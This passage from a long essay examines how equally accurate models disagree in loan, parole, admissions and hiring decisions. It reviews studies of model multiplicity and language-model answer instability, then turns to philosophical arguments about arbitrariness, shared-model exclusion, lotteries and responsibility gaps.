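Some disagreement between models is uncorrected error. If one model gives a group of applicants a 70% chance of repaying and another gives them 20%, at least one must be wrong, and the outcomes of similar borrowers can show which. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, used held-out data to correct such errors, often bringing disagreement close to zero while keeping the models competitively accurate. The method requires records of similar people, which the lender in the example doesn't have.

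Developers can also add constraints. If the lender's training procedure slightly penalised large weights, both weights would end just below 0.5 whatever the seed, and the applicant with a job but no direct debit would always be refused. Her refusal would then depend on the penalty, which the developer probably added for some other purpose. A constraint reduces arbitrariness only if there is a good reason for its effect on people like her. Singh and Castillo, for example, required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's risk score. They think such requirements may partly explain why their models agreed much more than the theoretical minimum. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* reports that adding requirements when choosing a model has not resolved the problem in deep learning.

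Fixing the seed makes a decision repeatable but no less arbitrary. If the developer always uses the seed that starts the weights at (−0.2, 0.4), the applicant will score 0.2 every time, as will everyone else with a job and no direct debit. The lender will treat like cases alike, and an auditor can reproduce every refusal. But the developer still has no reason to use that seed rather than the one that starts the weights at (0.3, −0.1), with which they would all have got their loans. She has in effect tossed a coin once and applied the result to everyone. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi cite the phrase "arbitrarily consistent" for such decisions.

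The amount of arbitrariness can also be predictable. When Cooper repeated the COMPAS experiment with new sets of models, the share of people whose predictions amounted to a coin toss stayed almost the same. So a developer who can't justify an applicant's result can still check, before the lender makes a decision, whether it depends on the seed. She has to train several models and compare them, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network but little for a set of decision trees.

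## How often arbitrary modelling choices change real decisions

Researchers have trained and compared models in this way on many datasets. The share of people whose prediction changes with the choice of model has ranged from a few percent to more than half, depending on the data and on how thoroughly the researchers searched. But these figures cover only predictions, which the person making the decision may not follow.

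### Early results from American crime records

Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets about people in the American justice system, the largest with 114,522 records. In most of them, the task was to predict whether someone would be arrested again. For each person, the researchers searched for a linear model that reversed that person's prediction and had an error rate at most one percentage point higher than the best model's. They found one for between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset. In the COMPAS data on rearrests, the figure was 44%, and replacing the best model with one particular rival changed 17% of the predictions.

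The choice of model mattered more for some groups than others. When models predicted arrests for violent crime, that choice could change the prediction for 72.9% of the Black people in the COMPAS data but only 37.2% of the white people.

These figures come from a thorough search. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models on the rearrest data in a more ordinary way, varying only the penalties on large weights, they found conflicting predictions for 10% of people rather than 44%. A developer who tries a few settings will probably see a figure closer to 10%. The other models still exist, though, and a prisoner denied parole could point to one and ask why the court didn't use it.

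Cooper and colleagues measured how often models conflict. They trained 101 random forests (groups of decision trees that vote) on the COMPAS data, each on a different random sample of the training records. For about half of the people, the forests were more evenly divided than 82% to 18%, and for nearly a quarter, they split almost down the middle. In another standard dataset, where the task is to predict income, at least about 95% of the forests agreed for most people, although the predictions for men were less stable than those for women.

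COMPAS is therefore a bad case, partly because rearrest is hard to predict. Even the best linear model was wrong about a third of the time, and less accurate models can disagree on more cases. Drawing new training records also probably changes a model more than changing the seed does.

### Seventy-eight models for Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a low, medium or high risk of reoffending, which staff and judges consider when they decide on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo collected records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to identify who had returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. They then trained simple scoring systems that multiply each fact by a whole number and add the results.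 Using ten random seeds, they collected 78 models that were about equally accurate and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups.

They tested these models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. These figures imply that, for the remaining 30% or so, two models agreed roughly 70% of the time, as they would if 64 of the 78 gave the same result. Most people in this group had scores close to the cutoff.

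The models gave widely varying weights to the same facts, but different weights can still lead to the same decisions. Suppose one model adds five points for a violent record and two for drug use, and another adds two and five. A prisoner with both gets seven points from either model, and a prisoner with neither gets none. The decisions can differ only for prisoners with one but not the other, and there are few of those if the two facts usually occur together.

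This works only because both models count both facts against the prisoner. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative weights, so a fact that raises the risk in one model can't lower it in another. That rules out pairs of weights like the 12 and −11 that fitted the lender's records well. They also limited the differences in error rates between groups, which ruled out more models. Models in earlier studies only had to be accurate enough, which may be partly why they agreed less, though Singh and Castillo did not test this.

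The difference may also come from how each study searched for models. Singh and Castillo collected the models their procedure happened to find, and say they did not establish whether some other acceptable model would reverse a given person's prediction. Marx and colleagues did check this, and their count was more than four times the count from ordinary training. So the 30% in Catalonia can't be compared directly with the 44% in the COMPAS data, and a more thorough search might well raise the Catalonia figure.

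### When a person makes the final decision

Differences between models may not matter much if a person decides and the model only advises. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective American university. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's estimate of how likely the university was to admit the applicant. The researchers trained one model on a single year of past decisions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate and neither gave higher scores overall, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

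Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.0% of those whose lower score was displayed. The estimated difference of 0.42 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. It also didn't grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, as would be expected if the officers had been relying on the scores.

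The experiment is strong evidence because the officers were randomly shown one score or the other. The data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point, but an effect of that size could still matter. When the university admits only 4% of a group, one more point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter.

Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers mostly ignored the scores or used them while making allowances for small differences. The university used the scores as rough guidance, never as a cutoff, and experienced officers also read the essays and recommendation letters. Scores can matter more elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences, though judges still showed leniency to young defendants.

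The lender that refused the woman a loan had no such safeguard, so if two models had put her on different sides of the cutoff, the choice between them would have determined whether she got the loan.

### Asking a language model again

With language models, the answer can change even if nobody trains a new model. A different run or a different wording may be enough.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised the facts and both sides' arguments from 500 American appeal cases in which the judges had split two to one. They asked three models 20 times per case which party should win, with the temperature set to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 changed its answer in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. Newer models have replaced all three, the cases were unusually hard, and one different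 answer out of 20 counted as a change. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found none of the analysis unsound, and the answers differed only in the weight given to each argument.

More recent work suggests that language models can still give different answers when asked the same question again. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two AI-written answers is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that these verdicts changed 13.6% of the time on average when the model compared the same two answers again. For 28% of the questions, they changed more than 20% of the time.

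A model can give consistent answers to an identical request but change them when the request is set up differently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model, answered questions about contracts. Its answers agreed when the researchers repeated a request unchanged, but three changes to how the request was set up altered 6, 24 and 21 of 90 answers. A lender that tested such a model only by running the same request twice would wrongly conclude that its decisions were stable.

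In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much rewording the instructions changes a model judge's answers. They gave 25 judges 880 items, using each of two wordings twice. To isolate the effect of rewording, they subtracted the variation between answers to the same wording from the variation between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, and by a practically meaningful amount on two. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary from one to five instead of choosing between two options.

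The study closest to a real decision about a person is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which used 1,000 complaints about banks and other financial firms that American consumers had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes, while keeping the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Depending on the system, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

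The people affected are a large group compared with those who got any money, because the systems rarely awarded it. Little of the instability came from prejudice about style. Groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they got money, and the systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to style. Some of the rewrites accidentally changed the facts. Two other language models audited the rewrites and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of those they checked, but the instability persisted among rewrites that neither had flagged.

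Arbitrary details can also change how language models judge job applications. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias based on applicants' names. But when a model compared two résumés, the order in which it saw them significantly affected which one it chose. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that models that are good at picking stronger candidates may still change their decisions when only a résumé's wording or layout changes.

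Switching to another model can matter more than any of this. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of résumés. This result compares separate models, so it doesn't show how many answers change when a provider updates one of them.

The newest models may be steadier. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions typically moved GPT-6 Luna's overall score by less than one percentage point, about as much as running it again did. But many individual answers can change even when the overall score is steady, just as two equally accurate models can give different answers in many cases.

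### What it costs to remove the arbitrariness

A developer with many equally accurate models could look for a good reason to prefer one. Marx and colleagues tried this with the COMPAS data by choosing the models whose accuracy differed least between Black people and everyone else. But 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that measure too.

The developer could instead keep all the models and combine their predictions by vote. Voting cancels out many quirks of individual models and often improves accuracy. But it requires training and running perhaps a hundred models instead of one, and that many scoring systems are much harder to read. Haghighat and colleagues propose avoiding this by reconciling the models' predictions and then training a single readable model to imitate the result.

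Voting does little to make decisions less arbitrary for people on whom the models are almost evenly split. If 51 of 101 models refuse an applicant, another 101 might well approve her. Similarly, when Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the decisions, disagreement about money fell by less than one percentage point. Using a single standard style removed most of the gaps by education and social class in one system's decisions, but it didn't make decisions about individuals more stable.

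Cooper and colleagues therefore let their system decline to decide when self-consistency was below 0.75. In the income data, a single forest was wrong about 17% of people on average. The system that could decline was wrong about only 8% of the people it classified. It would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the others, so little was lost by withholding most of those predictions. But somebody else has to decide those cases, and in the COMPAS data almost half of the people would have fallen below the threshold. Taking a vote among forests before checking for agreement left fewer cases undecided in the income data, but raised the error rate on the cases it decided to 14%. The people who take over the undecided cases may not be any more consistent, since those are often the hardest ones.

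Another option is to pick a model at random for each person. This takes little extra effort once the models exist, and each decision can be traced to one readable model, but it still depends on chance. Singh and Castillo point out that people often dislike randomisation, which is a separate question from whether it is fairer than always using the same arbitrary model.

Singh and Castillo recommend that RisCanvi give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. A prisoner then counts as likely to reoffend only if every model predicts it. The table gives the results for people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders whom the method identified and the share of non-reoffenders whom it cleared.

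| Method | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now in use | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| One new scoring system (average of ten) | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with using a single new model, taking the lowest score would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people but miss about 77 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety, but stress that the current tool misses far more reoffenders. They are right, but the current tool flags very few people, so it is easy to miss fewer reoffenders than it does.

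The policy also had a higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models, choosing one at random or giving everyone their highest score, but it beat a single new model by only 0.6 points. The difference in overall accuracy was larger, at 71.2% against 64.6%, but about 71% of these people never reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is about as accurate as the policy.

Singh and Castillo give two reasons for the policy's success. One is that most people don't reoffend, so resolving doubts in a prisoner's favour is usually correct. The other is a gap in the training data. Someone released in 2016 who soon went back to prison was in the data, but someone released that year who stayed out was not, because five years hadn't passed. As a result, about 55% of the training records were of reoffenders, compared with 29% of the people in the test. Leniency may have partly made up for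 this. They note that any recidivism model trained on recent releases will have the same gap, but models for other purposes may not.

The number of models also matters. Adding a model to the set can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so a prison that trained 500 models would miss at least as many reoffenders as one that used only the first 78 of them. Someone has to decide how many models to train and how accurate they must be, and those choices can be arbitrary too.

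Singh and Castillo defend the policy for punitive decisions, where overestimating the risk harms the person being judged and the law already requires judges to resolve doubts in a defendant's favour. It is harder to apply to loans. A lender that approved every applicant accepted by at least one of its 78 models would make more bad loans, and would probably pass some of the cost on to other borrowers. A university with a fixed number of places couldn't be lenient to everyone, because each applicant admitted on her most favourable score would take a place from someone else.

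## When an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects

Suppose the refused applicant learns that a different seed would have put her risk at 17% and got her the loan. She has had bad luck, but whether the lender has also wronged her depends on which of several complaints she makes.

### Four complaints about a refusal

She could complain that the lender can't give her a reason for refusing her. It can explain why it uses a model and why it refuses people above 20%, but not why it used a model that gives her 24% when an equally accurate one gives her 17%. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) warn in *Model Multiplicity* that such cases may lead to a "crisis in justifiability".

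She could also complain that the lender treated similar cases differently. That complaint is harder to defend, because a fixed model gives everyone with the same file the same score. She would have to compare herself with someone who was just as likely to repay but whose file differed in some irrelevant detail.

Or she could complain that she deserved the loan because she would have repaid it. This is a complaint about the error, whether or not the error was arbitrary, because she would still have lost the loan if every good model had given her 24%.

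A second lender approved this woman's loan, but every lender might refuse a less lucky applicant because they all use the same model.

### One refusal and many

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that being shut out everywhere is the complaint that matters. Their argument is about private employers and lenders, and goes roughly like this:

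1. A refusal is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, as when a manager who wants good staff interviews only people with purple shoelaces.
2. Employers and lenders have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own aims well.
3. So an arbitrary refusal doesn't in itself wrong the applicant.
4. Shutting someone out of much of an important area of life, such as work or credit, does serious harm and needs a justification.
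5. When many institutions apply the same arbitrary rule, they can shut someone out in this way, and an arbitrary rule has no justification.
6. So many institutions can wrong a person by applying a rule that would not wrong her if only one of them applied it.

They reach their definition of "arbitrary" by ruling out others. They reject "unpredictable" because applicants have no general right to a predictable lender, "unconstrained by rules" because a model is itself a rule, and "bad for society" because the decision would then wrong society rather than the applicant. The remaining definition is that a lender's decision is arbitrary when its method is bad for its own business. Under that definition, a refused borrower would be complaining that the lender should have made more money.

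Creel and Hellman similarly argue that although explanations help expose illegal discrimination, let people correct false data and tell them what to improve, these benefits don't give applicants a right to a sensible rule. As for treating like cases alike, people are alike only relative to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not at basketball. If the purpose is to find people who will repay, a model that treats two equally reliable borrowers differently is merely imperfect. But an employer who advertises certain criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants who relied on the advertisement, and one who rejects people because of their race wrongs them whether or not the decision is arbitrary.

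By this definition, the lender's model isn't arbitrary if no other model would make the lender more money, even though the seed determined the outcome of the woman's case. But the argument seems to apply here too. If she has no right to a better model, it is hard to see why she would have a right to whichever of several equally good models favours her. Black and colleagues report a similar point by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, that no one is entitled to one model over an equally accurate alternative.

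One could accept this and still think the lender owed her some thought. Black and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when somebody makes it without considering it, perhaps without even knowing there is a choice. On that view, her complaint is that nobody noticed her result could have gone either way, not that the lender ran its business badly.

### Ten employers with one model

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, that probability is 0.2.

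If 1,000 such people apply to all ten employers, the shared model and independent errors should each produce about 2,000 wrongful rejections. With independent errors, each person gets two on average and almost certainly some offers too, whereas with the shared model, about 200 people get ten rejections each and the other 800 get none. An auditor who examined any one employer would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

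Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) report in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue. Its customers may not all have identical models, though. In the example, a second model with independent errors, used by half the employers, would cut the chance of being rejected by every employer from 0.2 to 0.04, and a third would cut it to 0.008. But Creel and Hellman doubt that more competition would be enough, because rival companies often train on the same data.

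*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports that doubt. It compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more plausible. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

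The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants shut out by the models may have been unsuited to the job, which would make their exclusion reasonable.

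Another of their simulations favours shared models in some respects. Thirty firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so 30 people got jobs whether or not the firms shared a model. When they did, the people hired got jobs they liked better, because the same few received many offers and could choose among them. But sending 30 applications instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to be hired when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. That smaller benefit is fairer to people who can't send many applications, but it also means that someone the model underrates can't do much about it by trying elsewhere. Creel and Hellman's argument depends on people losing that option, so it survives even if the number of jobs stays the same.

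In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open language models a job vacancy and two candidates' profiles, and asked which one to interview. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time. Independent coin tosses would exclude about 1% of candidates. The models excluded 5.6% in their original form and 17.3% after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

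Most of that increase came from the models agreeing on things other than race, sex or age, probably qualifications. A candidate whom nine models rank as the weaker of two may be the weaker, so 17.3% isn't a rate of wrongful exclusion. The difference between age groups is more worrying, because the researchers put different names and graduation dates on the same profiles. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Creel and Hellman would call this wrong even at a single employer, since it is discrimination. But post-training moved eight of the ten models against older candidates, and each came from a different developer, so a 50-year-old might not have done much better with an employer that bought from a different company.

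### When the state decides

A lender may pursue its own profit, even badly, but a parole board has no such interest of its own and owes both the public and the prisoner a decision made for good reasons. The prisoner also can't apply to another board, so a single arbitrary rule can shut him out as fully as rejections from ten employers would shut out a job applicant. Black and colleagues note that many legal scholars want protections based on due process against arbitrary algorithms, even where no single model dominates. Creel and Hellman could probably accept such protections for decisions by the state, since they allow that other rights can make arbitrariness matter.

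Singh and Castillo add that prisoners and the staff who assess them usually can't see the scoring rule, so a prisoner can't point out that an equally good model would have given him a lower score. They describe their policy of using the lowest score as a built-in appeal, which automatically gives him what he would have won by objecting.

Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025), as summarised by Ganesh and colleagues, argue that consistency matters more when there is only one decision-maker or the question is factual, even if the model was chosen arbitrarily, because people would otherwise lose trust. They think variety matters more when there are many decision-makers or the question is about values. On this view, a parole board should stick to one model, while employers should use different ones. But a prisoner whose result depended on the board's arbitrary choice of model would still get no reason for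 that result.

### Drawing lots

Jain and colleagues think some decisions should deliberately be left to chance. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital can't satisfy both, but it can give both a chance. Broome adds that if one claim is only slightly stronger, it would be odd for the other patient to have no chance. If the patients were 51% and 49% likely to survive, he would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims.

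The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%, the second will occasionally win. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. With 800 applicants for 200 places, for example, the top 100 would get places automatically, and the next 200 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 100. In one simulation where a quarter of people succeed, this reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. But with at least three decision-makers, it also reduced by more than 20% the share of people whom all of them rejected.

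They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for a year. A partial lottery lowered the share of places that went to such people by less than one percentage point. In another version, anyone whom all 11 retrained models ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many of the models ranked them there. Who enters the lottery therefore depends on where the models disagree, which a single model would not have revealed.

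This reasoning applies only when people have competing claims to something scarce. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant on the facts and not against other defendants. Loans are less clear, since a lender that can afford to lend to every reliable applicant has less reason to draw lots than a university with 200 places.

Creel and Hellman recommend a different lottery, which picks a model at random from several good ones for each decision. Suppose one model rejects Alice, a qualified applicant, and an equally good model rejects Juan instead. If ten employers each pick one of the two models at random, the chance that all ten reject Alice is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But in *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues doubt that equally good models will bring such benefits in practice. All the models rate some of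 the same qualified people as risky, and picking a model at random does not help them.

The public doesn't seem to like lotteries either. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) told 358 American adults that equally good models can disagree, then asked each to consider one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. Each participant chose eight times between two ways of settling a disagreement between models. They chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, and random selection 27.9% of the time. Keeping the original model was also unpopular, though usually less so than random selection.

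Learning about the disagreement didn't lower respondents' overall ratings of the AI's fairness. They became slightly more doubtful about its decisions but slightly more willing to see it used. Meyer and colleagues caution that the idea is hard to grasp and the cases were hypothetical. Nobody was told that their own result depended on the choice of model, so the refused applicant might feel more strongly. They also note that, for someone who faces a decision once, an unknown fixed model is mathematically no different from a random draw. The preference for a fixed model may therefore come from a feeling that somebody is in charge of it, although nobody is in charge of a choice between seeds. Respondents were also more open to chance when the model gave rewards than when it punished people, which roughly fits the limits that Jain and colleagues set.

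### If a better model was available

A developer used to be able to say she had no choice about which model to use, because she had to use the most accurate one. Black and colleagues argue that the existence of equally accurate models removes this defence. Suppose two models each get 92% of borrowers right, but one wrongly refuses Black applicants twice as often as white ones, while the other wrongly refuses both groups equally often. A developer who deploys the first has chosen the extra harm, since she could have avoided it without losing accuracy. Multiplicity therefore gives developers more freedom and more responsibility. That responsibility can extend to the choice between models that make the same decisions. Black and colleagues mention two credit models with identical predictions. In one, the justification for a decision was the applicant's gender, and in the other it was income and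 tax payments.

Often, though, a developer never looks for a second model, so she has no alternative to choose. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies in housing, employment and credit have a duty to search, because equally good alternatives almost always exist. A developer who knows this and doesn't look resembles the truck driver who skipped the brake check. Her ignorance is her own doing, at least if a search was affordable. But if a reasonable search would have found nothing less harmful, her carelessness made no difference to the people the model refused.

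The argument is weakest when every alternative moves the error to someone else. Suppose the model that gives the woman 17% wrongly refuses a man whom the first model would have approved, and the two models agree about everyone else. They are equally harmful, so the developer didn't deploy the worse one. A thorough search might find 100 models that each wrongly refuse a different person, and the developer couldn't tell beforehand which of those people would repay. She can be responsible for differences between groups because she can measure them before deployment, but the same reasoning doesn't make her responsible for this woman's refusal.

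She and the lender could, however, choose what to do when models disagree. They could have sent such cases to a loan officer, and the officer at the second lender approved this same application. If they knew, or should have known, that some results depended on the seed, the woman can fairly ask why they let the seed determine her result.

Repeated exclusion is harder to attribute to anyone's choice. Ten employers may each search carefully and all buy the same excellent model, and none can tell from its own records that the other nine rejected the same people. Bone and colleagues think regulators should measure repeated exclusion, because individual firms can hardly detect it. The vendor, however, knows that all ten employers use its model and that anyone the model wrongly rejects may have nowhere else to apply.

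## The argument that some errors are no one's responsibility

The refused applicant can fairly ask why the lender let a random seed decide her case. Whether anyone deserves blame for that is a separate question. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for some of the harms done by learning machines.

The argument starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for a product. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user has control over the product because he knows what it will do, either from the operating manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

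Some accidents are nobody's fault even when no learning machine is involved. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. Each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is responsible, and society bears the loss. He then gives the vehicle a program that learns. It photographs the terrain it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and avoids ground that resembles terrain it found hard to cross. The vehicle falls into a hole again. This time the operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars.

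The argument can be put like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case, because it follows rules that they didn't write and can't check.
3. Its operators can't either, since no manual lists what it will do and they often can't supervise it in time.
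4. The machine is not a fitting target of blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for some of the harms that such machines cause.

Matthias hardly defends the fourth premise. Berber and Srećković defend it by arguing that blame requires a moral agent with consciousness and intentions, and they don't find it plausible that present machines have these. The second premise is weaker for the lender's fixed model than for most of Matthias's examples, which keep learning in use, such as a lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

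The conclusion alone isn't alarming, since Matthias accepts it calmly about the first Mars vehicle. He worries because such cases are becoming common and most people won't give up the machines. Who gets hurt probably matters too. NASA lost its own vehicle, whereas the refused applicant had no say in how the lender assessed her.

### Five steps from an error to a person

The table lists the steps that Berber and Srećković say someone would have to take to hold a person responsible for a model's error. It distinguishes the obstacles caused by the three properties from those that any large organisation might create.

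| Step | Obstacles from the three properties | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the error | Inscrutability: reviewers can't check the reasoning | Too many decisions to review |
| Find its source | Inscrutability and self-programming: the fault may lie in the model or its data, and no person wrote the rule | Trade secrecy |
| Show that someone could have foreseen it | All three | Hidden faults in records collected over many years |
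| Pick out the person | Few | Many people, each with part of the knowledge or power |
| Make the consequences stick | None | Missing legal and professional procedures |

Each step leaves fewer cases. If each step removed half of the remaining errors, someone would face consequences for about 31 errors in every thousand.

An obvious remedy for the first step is to have people check the decisions. Matthias answers that if every machine could have its own human expert, nobody would need the machine, and Berber and Srećković add that it makes little sense for slower and less reliable people to check it. But these objections only rule out checking every decision, and the lender could still check a sample, or all the decisions about applicants close to the cutoff.

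Trade secrecy can stop outsiders from completing the second step. Unless a court orders disclosure, it leaves the investigation to the model's owner, who may have little incentive to find anything.

The difficulty at the fourth step is known as the problem of many hands. The candidates for blame include the designers, their managers, the company that uses the model and the authority that allowed it. Suppose an analyst at the developer knows that few past borrowers had recently moved, but has no say over how the lender uses the model. A manager at the lender could send applicants who recently moved to a loan officer, but doesn't know that the model had little data on them. Together they have the knowledge and control that blame requires, but neither has both. Berber and Srećković describe a related problem, "two-way nescience", in which people who build models often know little about the field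 that will use them, and people in that field know little about models. Both problems could also arise without machine learning, for example between a bank and the firm that wrote its paper rulebook.

The sequence also conflates errors for which nobody is held responsible with errors for which nobody is responsible. A hit-and-run driver is to blame even if the police never find him. Likewise, someone may be responsible for an error even if nobody notices it, traces it or imposes a penalty. Only the third step, and the fourth when knowledge and power are split, can show that no one meets the conditions for blame. So Berber and Srećković have good reason to expect many errors for which nobody is held responsible, but fewer for which nobody is responsible.

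### Three reviewers and no veto

Splitting up a decision can create a gap in responsibility even when everyone involved knows all the facts. Suppose three engineers review a product, and the company blocks its release only if at least two of them object. All three approve it, and the product injures someone. None of them could have stopped the release alone, because a single objection would not have been enough. The same gap can arise whether the product is a machine learning model or a ladder.

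Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody had such a strategy, the outcome is a responsibility gap. If a single objection were enough to block the release, each engineer would have had such a strategy, and all three would be responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion and warn that it lets people blame each other. If two objections were required, no engineer could have blocked the release alone, so there would be a gap instead.

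Having people decide in turn can sometimes make someone responsible for a failure. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men. The team is disqualified unless Ann and one of the men wear the same colour. If all three choose at once and Ann matches neither man, nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses an example of three polluting factories and also concludes that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for individual responsibility.

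But taking turns doesn't let any of the three engineers block the release alone. Once the first has approved, the second can't block it without the third, and once two have approved, the third can't block it at all. Jiang and Naumov give a similar example in which a clemency board and a governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If neither supports him, neither could have saved him alone, whichever of them decided first.

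Naumov and Tao consider cases where everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that responsibility gaps disappear if and only if every path that events could take includes a point at which one person could alone have secured either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship". Their example is a dean who can settle a question or hand it to a three-member committee that votes by majority. The dean is always responsible for the result, while no committee member is ever individually responsible. By the same reasoning, a manager who could have blocked the product herself but left the decision to the three engineers is responsible for its release.

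Gaps are harder to find in a large organisation. Three people with two options each produce eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand, but thirty people produce more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps, when the rules are given as a compact description instead of a full table, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

The definition they all use is demanding. The gap covers only responsibility for the product's release, so each engineer still deserves blame if she approved it without opening the test results, even though her objection alone would have changed nothing.

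The lender had more control over the outcome than the engineers, because it could have approved this woman's loan whatever anyone else did. If the lender isn't to blame, it must be because of something it didn't know.

### Foreseeing some errors and foreseeing this one

The lender knew that about 80 decisions in every thousand would be wrong, but not that this would be one of them. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, he writes, that does not rule out errors, so it does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point".

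Ordinary blame, however, often rests on knowing what kind of harm an act can cause, not on foreseeing the particular harm. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) describes Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow to avoid her. Although he had no idea that he would hit this pedestrian, he is still responsible, because he could have stayed sober and knew what drunk driving can lead to.

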